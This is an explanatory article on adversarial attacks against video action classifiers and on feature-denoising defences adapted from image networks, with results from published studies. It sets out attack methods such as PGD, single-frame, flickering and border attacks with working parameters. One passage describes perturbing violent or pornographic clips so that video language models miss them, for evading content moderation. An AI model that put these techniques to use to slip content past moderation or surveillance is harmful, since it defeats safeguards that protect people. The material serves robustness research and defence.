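# Adversarial robustness of video classifiers and feature denoising defences adapted from image networks

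## What is an adversarially robust video classifier?

A video classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a short video and returns one label from a fixed list. In most of the research, the labels are human actions, such as archery, playing the cello or brushing teeth. An adversarially robust video classifier still returns the right label after someone has made small changes to the video to cause a wrong one.

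Ordinary video classifiers are not robust in this sense. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) tested a common network, the 3D ResNet-18, which labelled 76.90 percent of its test videos correctly. When an attack could shift each colour value by at most 4 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, accuracy fell to 2.56 percent. Random guessing among the 101 possible labels would score about 1 percent.

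Some people have practical reasons to try this. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the robustness of video classifiers, mentions attackers who want to get a video past content moderation, or change the action a surveillance system recognises, while the video still looks ordinary to a human viewer.

### From clip to label

A digital video is a sequence of frames, each a grid of pixels with red, green and blue values. The classifier usually takes in a clip, which is a short stack of frames sampled from the video. The clip is a tensor (an array of numbers with several axes), $X \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times H \times W \times C}$, where T is the number of frames, H and W are their height and width, and C = 3 is the number of colour channels.

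The 3D ResNets in *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?* (Hara, Kataoka and Satoh, 2017) take clips of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels. They later became a standard backbone in robustness work, meaning the classification network to which researchers add a defence. Each clip holds 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers, sixteen times as many as a single frame, and an attacker may be free to change all of them. To label a longer video, Hara and colleagues cut it into consecutive clips and chose the class with the highest average score across them.

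Video classifiers differ mainly in where they combine information from different frames. A 3D convolutional network does this from the first layer. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights, called the kernel, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a feature map. On an image, the kernel might cover 3 × 3 pixels. A 3D version of that kernel covers the same patch in three consecutive frames (3 × 3 × 3) and slides through time as well as across the picture.

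In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) explained that 3D convolution preserves the time axis. A 2D convolution that treats stacked frames as extra colour channels produces a flat image from each kernel, so the time axis is lost after one layer, whereas a 3D convolution produces another volume that retains it. They also trained several nearly identical networks that differed in how many frames each kernel spanned. Three-frame kernels performed best, and one-frame kernels performed clearly worst.

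A 3D ResNet stacks such convolutions in residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the block's input: $z_i = z_{i-1} + \mathcal{F}(z_{i-1})$. After the last block, the network averages each channel over all positions and time steps, and a final layer converts these averages into one score per class. The "18" in 3D ResNet-18 is the number of layers.

The 2D alternative merges information across frames only at the end. In f-R2D, the version in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a 2D network processes every frame separately with the same weights, and a final averaging step combines the results, so shuffling the frames would not change the output. Such networks have still recognised actions surprisingly well, because a single frame can contain strong clues, such as a swimming pool. *Temporal Segment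 Networks* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential variant that divides the video into equal segments, draws a short snippet at random from each, runs the same network over every snippet and averages the scores. Since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, a few snippets can cover a long video with little computation.

A video transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) makes each token from either a square patch of a single frame or a "tubelet", a small block that spans several frames, and adds a learned vector that encodes its position. Layers of self-attention then replace every token with a mixture of all tokens, weighted by how well they match, so even the first layer can connect the first frame with the last. Finally, a linear classifier turns a dedicated classification token, or the average of all tokens,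 into class scores.

Comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation. Tubelets of 2 × 16 × 16 would divide the 16-frame clip above into 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 tokens, which makes about 154,000 pairs, and doubling the frames would quadruple that number. Arnab and colleagues therefore also built variants that need less computation because they relate tokens within each time step and across time steps in separate operations.

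These differences matter less to an attacker than the fact that every design is a differentiable function from the numbers in the clip to the class scores. An attacker can therefore use the same kind of gradient calculation that tunes the weights during training to find which way to change each pixel.

### The datasets

Three collections of labelled videos recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Year | Classes | Videos | Source recordings | Average length |
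|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 2011 | 51 | 6,766 | 3,312 | about 3 s |
| UCF101 | 2012 | 101 | 13,320 | about 2,500 | about 7 s |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | 400 | 306,245 | 306,245 | about 10 s |

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from UCF101, a dataset of YouTube videos (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012). It is usually split into 9,537 training videos and 3,783 test videos, so one percentage point of test accuracy is about 38 videos. The dataset's videos are less varied than their number suggests. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* that seven of them show the same person brushing their hair in the same recording. To avoid this, they took every Kinetics video from a different recording.

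Hara and colleagues found that even the shallow 3D ResNet-18 overfitted when trained from scratch on the small datasets UCF101 and HMDB-51, but not on the larger Kinetics. Researchers therefore often train a network on Kinetics first and then fine-tune it on the smaller dataset.

### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input $X + \delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, where X is an ordinary clip and δ is a perturbation that somebody chose for this purpose. The perturbation has to be small, or the attacker could simply replace the video with another one. The perturbation budget ε states how small, and a norm states what "small" means:

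$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of ε = 4 under this norm lets the attacker change every number in the clip by up to 4 levels. Some papers write the same budget as 4/255 because they rescale intensities to run from 0 to 1. The L2 norm measures the overall length of the perturbation, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or tiny changes to many within the same budget. Budgets under different norms can't be compared directly. A perturbation that changes all 602,112 values by 4 has an L-infinity norm of 4 but an L2 norm of about 3,100. Some attacks specific to video, such as a faint flicker of whole frames, are limited in other ways.

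Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access, and either queries the model repeatedly or computes the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. Such perturbations often do transfer. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) computed perturbations on SigLIP, an openly available image-and-text model, with a budget of 16/255. On an action recognition task, they succeeded in 48.8 percent of cases against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3 percent against GPT-5 mini.

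The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),\,y))\big).$$

Here F is the classifier with weights θ, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ has one number for each value in the clip, and the sign of that number shows whether raising the value would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the signs, moves by the step size α, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which brings the perturbation back within the budget if it has gone outside.

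Suppose one red value in a frame is 120, with ε = 4, α = 1 and a starting δ of 0. If the gradient at this value is +0.003, its sign is +1, so δ becomes 1 and the red value becomes 121. The projection leaves it unchanged because it is within the permitted range of 116 to 124. A gradient of +3 would have produced the same move. The same step also moves every other value in the clip with a nonzero gradient up or down by 1. The attack then computes a new gradient on the altered clip. If the sign at the red value stays positive, the value reaches 124 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 125, and the projection would bring it back to 124.

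Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, extended PGD from images to video in this way, taking the gradient with respect to the entire clip. Five steps, with the numbers from the worked example, were enough to make the 3D ResNet-18's accuracy collapse. On the usual UCF101 split, that means the model classified roughly 2,909 videos correctly before the attack and 97 after it. An L2 version of PGD, with a budget of 160, reduced accuracy to 3.25 percent.

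A more accurate network is no safer. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) attacked a much deeper 3D ResNeXt-101, and its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 2.65 percent at ε = 4. Lo (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video*, reports a drop from 89.0 to 3.3 percent for a network of the same design. Kinfu and Vidal also found that PGD on video is sensitive to step size. At ε = 4 the most damaging step was about 1, and much smaller or larger steps made the attack noticeably weaker.

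Newer architectures are also vulnerable. Plinskiy and colleagues attacked 100 videos from Kinetics-400 with a close relative of PGD, using 20 steps at ε = 8/255. Averaged over their models, which include recent transformers, 5.2 percent of the videos were still classified correctly.

### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered videos that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified videos that the attack causes the model to misclassify. For the 3D ResNet-18 above, it is (76.90 − 2.56) / 76.90, or about 97 percent.

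These measures can rank models differently. In the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, the transformer-based UniFormerV2 has a clean accuracy of 86.73 percent, compared with 67.84 percent for the ten-year-old temporal segment network. But averaged over the benchmark's attacks, the attack success rate is also higher for UniFormerV2, at 68.89 percent compared with 58.41 percent. Its robust accuracy is therefore slightly lower, at 26.98 percent compared with 28.21 percent.

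Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because the attack may miss damaging perturbations. If PGD finds none, a stronger test such as AutoAttack, or an adaptive attack designed for a particular defence, may still find one.

### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence so far is to train on attacked examples. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small on clean data. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst perturbation within the budget:

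$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(F(X+\delta;\theta),\,y) \Big].$$

The attacker tries to maximize the loss, and the defender tries to minimize that maximum. Nobody can solve for the maximum exactly in a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. Training uses two nested loops. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and runs K steps of PGD on a batch of training clips to raise the loss. The outer loop then holds the perturbed clips fixed and updates the weights once to lower the loss. For the next batch, the attack runs again against the updated network.

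Adversarial training with PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training, because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as one update of the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that training with K PGD steps takes roughly K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, and that the methods then in use took 3 to 30 times as long. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven PGD steps took 5,418. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.84 percent of images correctly, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. On clean images, the adversarially trained network was less accurate, at 87.25 percent compared with 95.01 percent.

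Shafahi and colleagues proposed a shortcut that uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It reached similar robustness in 785 minutes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the shortcut still takes more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while a well-tuned ordinary training run takes minutes.

Adversarial training adds computation only during training, and the finished network runs without any overhead, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Video classifiers already take more computation to train than image classifiers, because a 16-frame clip holds sixteen times the data of a single image of the same size. Adversarial training multiplies that computation. With the five PGD steps that Lo and colleagues used, every batch needs six forward and backward passes.

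## How do attacks on video differ from attacks on images?

The PGD attack described above treats a clip as one very large image. An attacker who uses the time axis has more options.

One advantage for attackers is that a 16-frame clip has sixteen times as many values to change as a single image. They often need to change only a small share of these, and can concentrate the perturbation in a few frames, each visible for a fraction of a second. They can also use patterns that a single image cannot contain, such as a slight change of colour from one frame to the next.

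### Attacks on a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, wanted to fool a classifier while leaving most frames untouched. Their main targets were networks in which an image network extracts features from each frame and a recurrent network then reads those features in order, carrying a memory forward. If an early frame corrupts that memory, later frames may not need any change. The attack minimises

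$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_2 \;-\; L(F(X+\delta;\theta),\,y),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation of frame t. There is no fixed budget here. Instead, λ sets how heavily the attack weighs the size of the perturbation against the classifier's loss.

The sum in the first term is the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm, which favours perturbations in few frames. Suppose a perturbation has length 3 in one frame and 4 in another. Its L2 norm is 5, but its $\ell_{2,1}$ norm is 3 + 4 = 7. A perturbation of length 5 in a single frame has the same L2 norm but an $\ell_{2,1}$ norm of only 5.

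Wei and colleagues tested the attack on 40-frame videos from UCF101, changing either all the frames or only the first few. The success rate, which papers on video attacks usually call the fooling rate, was 100 percent with eight frames, 91.8 percent with four and 59.7 percent with one. Attacking fewer frames required larger changes, with the mean absolute perturbation rising from 0.07 for all 40 frames to 1.93 for one.

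Frame-saliency attacks use the gradient to decide which frames to change. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich et al., 2018) defines a frame's saliency as the average size of the loss gradient over its pixels. The attack changes the most salient frame by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, checks the label, and moves to the next frame if the label is still correct. A stronger variant recomputes the gradient after each frame.

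Inkawhich and colleagues attacked a classifier that works only from optical flow, an estimate of how each point in the picture moves between neighbouring frames. Traditional flow algorithms don't provide a usable gradient, so the researchers estimated the flow with a neural network, FlowNet2. This let them propagate the gradient of the loss back to the original pixels.

On UCF101, the classifier labelled 74.01 percent of 11-frame stacks correctly before the attack. At ε = 0.005 (about 1.3 out of 255 intensity levels, if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1), the stronger saliency variant reduced accuracy to 3.80 percent, and its successful attacks changed an average of 2.94 frames. Accuracy fell only to 25.74 percent with a single step on all 11 frames, and to 25.25 percent with the weaker saliency variant. Recomputing the gradient therefore mattered far more than changing more frames.

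### Attacks on a single frame

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) limited the attacker to one frame and tested which frame was most vulnerable. They attacked each of the 32 frames in turn, using an iterative gradient attack closely related to PGD, on three networks trained on Kinetics-400. For two of the networks, every fourth frame was much more vulnerable than the others.

The architectures explain this pattern. I3D extends an image network's kernels through time. Its first convolution moves two frames at a time, and the next pooling layer halves the number of time steps again, so 32 frames become eight time steps. The first kernel spans five frames, but its weights have an average size of 0.10 for the last frame and 0.01 to 0.03 for the others. The network therefore relies mostly on one frame in four. SlowFast has two pathways, one that takes all 32 frames and one that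 takes every fourth. The vulnerable frames are exactly the eight that enter both. The third network, ir-CSN, doesn't skip frames in its first layers, and all its frames were similarly vulnerable.

When Hwang and colleagues attacked only the most vulnerable frame at ε = 4, they succeeded on 95 percent of videos against I3D, 90 percent against SlowFast and 79 percent against ir-CSN. At ε = 16, they succeeded on at least 97 percent against each of the three models.

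These attacks are also hard to see. Fifteen people who compared original and attacked videos reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos. The test used only four source videos, but the result is plausible because one frame lasts 33 to 40 milliseconds. The same people noticed the changes much more easily when they saw the attacked frame as a still image.

The choice of frame may also explain a large jump in success rates a year later. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, let the attacker shift pixels slightly as well as add noise. They limited the change with structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Against an I3D network on UCF101, with one of 40 frames changed and at most 100 search iterations, they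 found:

| Change to the video | Frame | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | first | 10.12% |
| Pixel shifts only | first | 29.99% |
| Noise and shifts | first | 47.57% |
| Noise and shifts | chosen by search | 99.89% |

The search accounts for more than half of the total gain. An attack that always changes the first frame may fail because that frame hardly affects the output, so its failure is weak evidence that a network is robust. The success rate also depends heavily on the budget. Mu and colleagues' full attack succeeded on 96.20 percent of videos when they required an SSIM of 0.96, but on only 35.44 percent when they required 0.98.

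In a live stream, an attacker may not know which frame the classifier will treat as the first. Hwang and colleagues therefore computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on any video, and added it to four frames in every 32, spaced so that one always landed on a vulnerable position. With a pattern computed from 1,000 videos, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, although it needed budgets of 32 to 64 levels.

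### Flickering

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) introduced the flickering attack, which adds the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and changes the offset from one frame to the next. Each offset consists of three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The I3D network attacked in the paper takes 90 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, so the attacker controls 270 numbers, whereas an ordinary perturbation of the same clip has about 13.5 million.

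The attack minimises a weighted sum of three quantities. One is a classification loss that reaches zero once a wrong class leads the correct one by a set margin. The other two keep the flicker hard to see:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\left(\left\|\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial t}\right\|_2^2 + \left\|\frac{\partial^2 \delta}{\partial t^2}\right\|_2^2\right).$$

$D_1$ penalises large offsets, and $D_2$ penalises offsets that change quickly from frame to frame or whose trend changes abruptly. In one juggling video, Pony and colleagues found that a smooth flicker with an average offset of 7.45 percent of the intensity range was less noticeable than a rougher one with an average of 2.97 percent.

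With a separate flicker for each video, the attack fooled I3D on every Kinetics-400 video tested, with an average offset of 1.0 percent of the pixel range, or about 2.6 levels. A universal flicker had to be much stronger. It succeeded on 93.0 percent of videos when offsets could reach 20 percent of the range (51 levels), but on only 26.2 percent when the limit was 5 percent. Some of this success doesn't depend on careful design, since a flicker that jumped randomly between the two extremes of the 20 percent limit fooled I3D on 48.0 percent of videos.

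Flickering can also work in the physical world, because changing the light in a room has much the same effect. Pony and colleagues controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi while a camera filmed a person ironing, and the classifier's label changed to "drawing". They acknowledge that people can see the universal version. People also noticed flickering easily in a viewing test by Hwang and colleagues, even though its perturbations were made for individual videos.

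### The six attacks in the main denoising study

Lo and colleagues, whose study provides most of the evidence on feature denoising in video, used six attacks not yet described in this section. All were white-box attacks with five steps. The table gives their limits and the accuracy of an undefended 3D ResNet-18 on UCF101 under each one. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 76.90 percent.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | Limit | Accuracy |
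|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | every value, by addition | 4 levels per value | 2.56% |
| L2 PGD | every value, by addition | L2 norm of 160 | 3.25% |
| MultAV | every value, by multiplication | factor of 1.04 up or down | 7.19% |
| Rectangular occlusion | a 30 × 30 rectangle in each frame | any intensity | 0.16% |
| Adversarial framing | a border 10 pixels wide | any intensity | 0.24% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 100 pixels in each frame | any intensity | 4.39% |

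**L2 PGD** uses the gradient itself instead of only its signs. Each step divides the gradient by its L2 norm and multiplies it by the step size, so values with larger gradients change more. Lo and colleagues list a step size of 1.0, five steps and a budget of 160. Each step has length 1, so the perturbation's norm can't exceed 5 and the budget never limits the attack. If intensities run from 0 to 1, a norm of 5 spread over a 16-frame clip is a typical change of about 1.6 levels per value on a 0–255 scale.

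**MultAV** multiplies each value by a factor. Lo and Patel (2020), in *MultAV*, took the idea from speckle, a kind of noise in radar and ultrasound images that grows with the strength of the signal. Each step multiplies a value by $\alpha_m$ if the gradient is positive and divides by it if the gradient is negative. A ratio bound $\epsilon_m$ then limits the result:

$$\max\left(\frac{x'}{x}, \frac{x}{x'}\right) \le \epsilon_m,$$

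where x is the original value and x′ the altered one. The difference from an additive attack is clearest for very dark and very bright values:

| Original value | Additive range, ε = 4 | Multiplicative range, $\epsilon_m$ = 1.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 21 to 29 | 24.0 to 26.0 |
| 100 | 96 to 104 | 96.2 to 104.0 |
| 200 | 196 to 204 | 192.3 to 208.0 |

MultAV changes bright areas most, and the outlines of objects show up in the perturbation. Lo and Patel argue that this makes the perturbation harder to deal with than noise unrelated to the picture. MultAV was weaker than L-infinity PGD against the undefended network, but training against PGD didn't fully protect against it. A network trained on PGD reached 41.61 percent accuracy under MultAV, compared with 47.00 percent for one trained on MultAV.

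Rectangular occlusion digitally simulates a sticker on an object. The attack covers about 7 percent of a 112 × 112 frame with a rectangle and uses PGD to set the colours inside it. The original image attack also searches for the most damaging position. Lo and Patel adapted the attack to video in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, but they skipped that search to save computation and placed the rectangle at random in each frame. A more thorough attacker could choose the positions too.

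Adversarial framing changes only the border of a video. The original version, described in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając et al., 2018), adds a border around the video and leaves its content intact. It uses the same border for every frame of every video. On UCF101, a 4-pixel adversarial border reduced the accuracy of a 3D ResNeXt-101 from 85.95 to 2.05 percent, while a random border of the same width reduced it only to 79.74 percent. With a 1-pixel adversarial border, accuracy was still 65.77 percent.

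Lo and Patel's version lets the attacker do more. It computes a new border for each video, lets it vary from frame to frame, and paints it over the outermost pixels. A 10-pixel border covers about a third of a 112 × 112 frame.

The **salt-and-pepper attack** picks 100 random pixels in each frame, less than 1 percent of the total, and uses PGD to set their colours. It constrains the number of changed pixels, known as the L0 norm. Here, too, the attacker doesn't optimise the positions.

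### Attacks without access to the model

A black-box attacker who queries the model must search over a great many values in a video, so narrowing the search helps. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) ranks frames by how much each contributes to the attack and perturbs only the key ones. The attack continues to search for a smaller set of frames as long as the average change per pixel stays below a bound.

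An attacker can instead transfer a perturbation from a substitute model, though early success rates varied widely. Wei and colleagues transferred perturbations between four networks that differed in how they combined the features of single frames, and 67 to 97 percent still worked. Mu and colleagues had less success between more dissimilar networks. When they changed seven frames, transfer between I3D and a recurrent network succeeded in 55 percent of cases in one direction and 10 percent in the other.

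Transfer was also weaker between different ways of computing optical flow. At ε = 0.005, the one-step attack by Inkawhich and colleagues only reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used a traditional flow algorithm from 69.61 to 65.34 percent, but at ε = 0.035 accuracy fell to 29.76 percent.

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack that needs neither queries nor repeated optimisation. The attack takes an unrelated video, finds the frame with the most motion, and uses a publicly available 3D network to extract a map of the features that most influence that network's decision. It then adds this map to every frame of the target video. On 100 UCF101 videos, the attack succeeded 70 percent of the time against C3D, an early 3D network, and 74 percent against I3D. An older attack that overlays scrolling comments reached 72 percent against C3D, but needed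 almost 4,000 queries per video.

Those headline figures are for maps extracted from the same kind of network as the target. When the map came from the other architecture, the success rate fell to 66 percent against I3D and 68 percent against C3D. These lower rates are a better guide to what an outsider could achieve. The perturbation is also not especially small. The reported image quality of about 29 to 30 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 9 levels, about twice the maximum that ε = 4 allows.

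FeatureFool also worked against language models that accept video. Tang and colleagues used it to alter 60 clips showing violence, crime or pornography, then asked two such models whether the content was present. VideoLLaMA2 missed it in about 76 percent of cases and ShareGPT4Video in about 71 percent.

### What this means for a defence

The simplest way to remove noise is to average neighbouring values, but which neighbours to use depends on the attack. Averaging within a frame does nothing against flickering, because if every red value in a frame has risen by 5, so has the average of any group of them. Averaging over time can weaken a flicker whose offsets go up and down. It can also reduce a perturbation of a single frame, to a sixteenth of its size in a 16-frame average. However, it also blurs real movement.

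Averaging over time has no effect on a pattern that stays the same in every frame, such as Żołna and colleagues' border or the FeatureFool map. Changing the order of the frames doesn't remove it either. When Tang and colleagues applied a defence that shuffles frames, FeatureFool's success rate against C3D on UCF101 fell only from 70 to 66 percent.

Rectangles and borders can contain extreme pixel values, which averaging mixes into the clean pixels nearby, so a defence would do better to ignore the affected region. Adversarial training on small changes doesn't teach a network to do this. A 3D ResNeXt-101 that Lo and Patel trained only on L-infinity PGD classified 49.0 percent of videos correctly under that attack, but 5.0 percent under rectangular occlusion and 0.6 percent under framing.

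## How does feature denoising work in image networks?

Feature denoising adds small blocks to a classification network to smooth its feature maps and weaken the noise an attack has added to them. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

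### Noise in the feature maps

A perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can change the pixels, but not how far the features then change. Xie and colleagues took a ResNet-50 image network trained on unaltered images and compared its feature maps for clean and attacked versions of the same picture. The attack could shift each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 256. In one pair, it changed the network's label from "digital clock" to "space heater". The clean picture produced high feature values mainly in regions with meaningful content, while the attacked picture also produced them across regions with no relevant content.

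The disturbance grows as it passes from layer to layer. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) had already called this an error amplification effect. Its experiments used networks that clean the image before classification. Under white-box attacks, one of these networks removed much more of the pixel noise than another, but its output led to more classification mistakes. The small amount of noise left in the pixels had grown large by the top layers. This is a reason to clean the features themselves, at several depths.

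The evidence for feature noise is mostly visual. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is easy to see but hard to measure, especially when comparing networks. Adding a denoising block and retraining changes the size and distribution of all the features, so a lower noise measurement afterwards doesn't necessarily mean less noise. They showed that feature maps look cleaner after a denoising operation than just before it, but the evidence that this helps classification is the network's accuracy under attack.

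### The denoising block

A denoising block first computes a smoothed copy of its input, then passes the copy through a 1×1 convolution, and finally adds the result to the original input:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i, \qquad y = D(x).$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of channel values at position i of the feature map, D is the denoising operation, and W is the matrix of weights in the 1×1 convolution. This convolution mixes the channels at each position without using values from neighbouring positions. For a map with 256 channels, W has 65,536 weights, which the network learns along with its other weights.

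The operation that worked best was non-local means, an older method for cleaning photographs. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions $\mathcal{L}$ in the map:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j.$$

The function f gives more weight to positions with similar features, and $\mathcal{C}(x)$ rescales the sum. Xie and colleagues tried two versions, following earlier non-local networks for video:

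$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad f(x_i,x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^T\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \mathcal{C}(x) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_i,x_j)$$

$$\text{Dot product:}\quad f(x_i,x_j) = x_i^T x_j, \qquad \mathcal{C}(x) = N$$

In the Gaussian version, θ and φ are two further 1×1 convolutions, and d is the number of channels. The weights for each position add up to 1 and are computed as in a transformer's self-attention. The dot-product version divides by the number of positions N instead, so its weights needn't add up to 1, and it has no learned parameters. Unlike ordinary self-attention, both versions average the features themselves rather than a learned transformation of them, so each channel keeps its meaning.

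Suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels, one that responds to clock digits and one to plain wall. Positions 1 to 3 show wall and position 4 shows the clock. An attack has added a false digit response of 1 at position 3. For simplicity, let θ and φ leave the features unchanged.

| Position | Input (digit, wall) | Gaussian weight when computing position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, wall | (0, 3) | 0.247 |
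| 2, wall | (0, 3) | 0.247 |
| 3, wall, attacked | (1, 3) | 0.502 |
| 4, clock | (3, 0) | 0.004 |

For the first weight, dividing the product 0 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 9 by √2 and exponentiating gives about 580. The same calculation gives about 580, 1,177 and 8 for the other positions, and dividing each of the four values by their sum gives the weights in the table. The new features at position 3 are about (0.51, 2.99), so the false digit response roughly halves while the wall response barely changes. At position 4, the real digit response only falls from 3 to 2.96. A plain average of all four positions would give a digit response of 1 everywhere, making the clock indistinguishable from the noise.

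Some of the false response remains, because positions 1 and 2 each pick up about 0.33 of it. Non-local means spreads an error over similar positions, so it works better when there are many. With 100 wall positions instead of three, the false response at the attacked one would fall to about 0.02. But a real attack disturbs many positions at once, and averaging cannot remove an error that they all share.

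With dot-product weights, position 3 becomes (4.75, 21). The values are larger because the weights add up to 7.75, but the false response has fallen from 33 to 23 percent of the wall response. The next convolution can learn to bring the values back to a useful scale.

Xie and colleagues also tried three filters that look only at a small neighbourhood Ω(i), such as the 3 × 3 patch around a position:

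$$\text{Bilateral:}\quad y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)} \sum_{j \in \Omega(i)} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

$$\text{Mean:}\quad y_i = \frac{1}{|\Omega(i)|} \sum_{j \in \Omega(i)} x_j \qquad\qquad \text{Median:}\quad y_i = \mathrm{median}\{x_j : j \in \Omega(i)\}$$

The bilateral filter is non-local means restricted to the patch. The mean filter gives every position in the patch equal weight, which also blurs real structure. The median filter takes the middle value in each channel separately and works well for removing isolated outliers. If a patch contains eight zeros and one false value of 9, the mean filter outputs 1 at its centre and the median filter outputs 0.

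All of these operations can damage useful features as well as noise. A residual connection preserves those features by adding the original input back, and the 1×1 convolution learns how strongly to apply the smoothed copy. In the example with Gaussian weights, if the convolution left its input unchanged, the final value at position 3 would be (1.51, 5.99). The false response would be 25 percent of the wall response, compared with 33 percent before the block. The complete block therefore weakens the noise less than denoising alone, but training can adjust W to change this balance.

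### Results against white-box attacks

Xie and colleagues added one denoising block at the end of each of ResNet-152's four main stages. They adversarially trained the networks with and without blocks in the same way, using 30 steps of PGD at ε = 16 and a step size of 1. Training the ResNet-152 without blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

The attacks in both training and testing were targeted, meaning they were designed to make the network give one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label, as in an untargeted attack. The target class was chosen at random for each image. In testing, an image counted as correct if the network still gave the right label.

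| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 52.5% | | 39.2% |
| The same with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| The same with blocks that lack the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% | |

The blocks raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points under the 10-step attack and by 3.4 points under the 2,000-step attack. The attacks became only slightly more effective between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so longer attacks would probably not have changed the result much. The attacker could also compute gradients through the blocks. This matters because attackers had already used approximate gradients to break several defences that clean pixels with operations that have no usable gradient.

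The best earlier result on this test was 27.9 percent under a 10-step attack, from a variant of adversarial training called adversarial logit pairing. The full improvement over it was 27.8 points, but the ResNet-152 without denoising blocks already accounted for 24.6 of them. Some of those 24.6 points came from a different backbone and other details, though even the smaller ResNet-101 without blocks reached 49.7 percent. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from well-executed, large-scale adversarial training.

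### What the blocks contribute

Adding a denoising block also adds weights and layers, which might help by themselves. Xie and colleagues tested this with a "null" block, which keeps the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but does no denoising. It adds as many weights as the blocks with a mean, median or dot-product operation. They also tried adding four ordinary residual blocks, which turns ResNet-152 into ResNet-164. Under white-box attacks, every denoising block did better than both alternatives. The ordinary blocks helped somewhat, so part of the gain over the plain ResNet-152 may come from the larger network.

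The choice of denoising operation mattered less than whether the network had one at all. Even the mean filter improved accuracy, and the Gaussian version of non-local means was only marginally better than the dot-product version.

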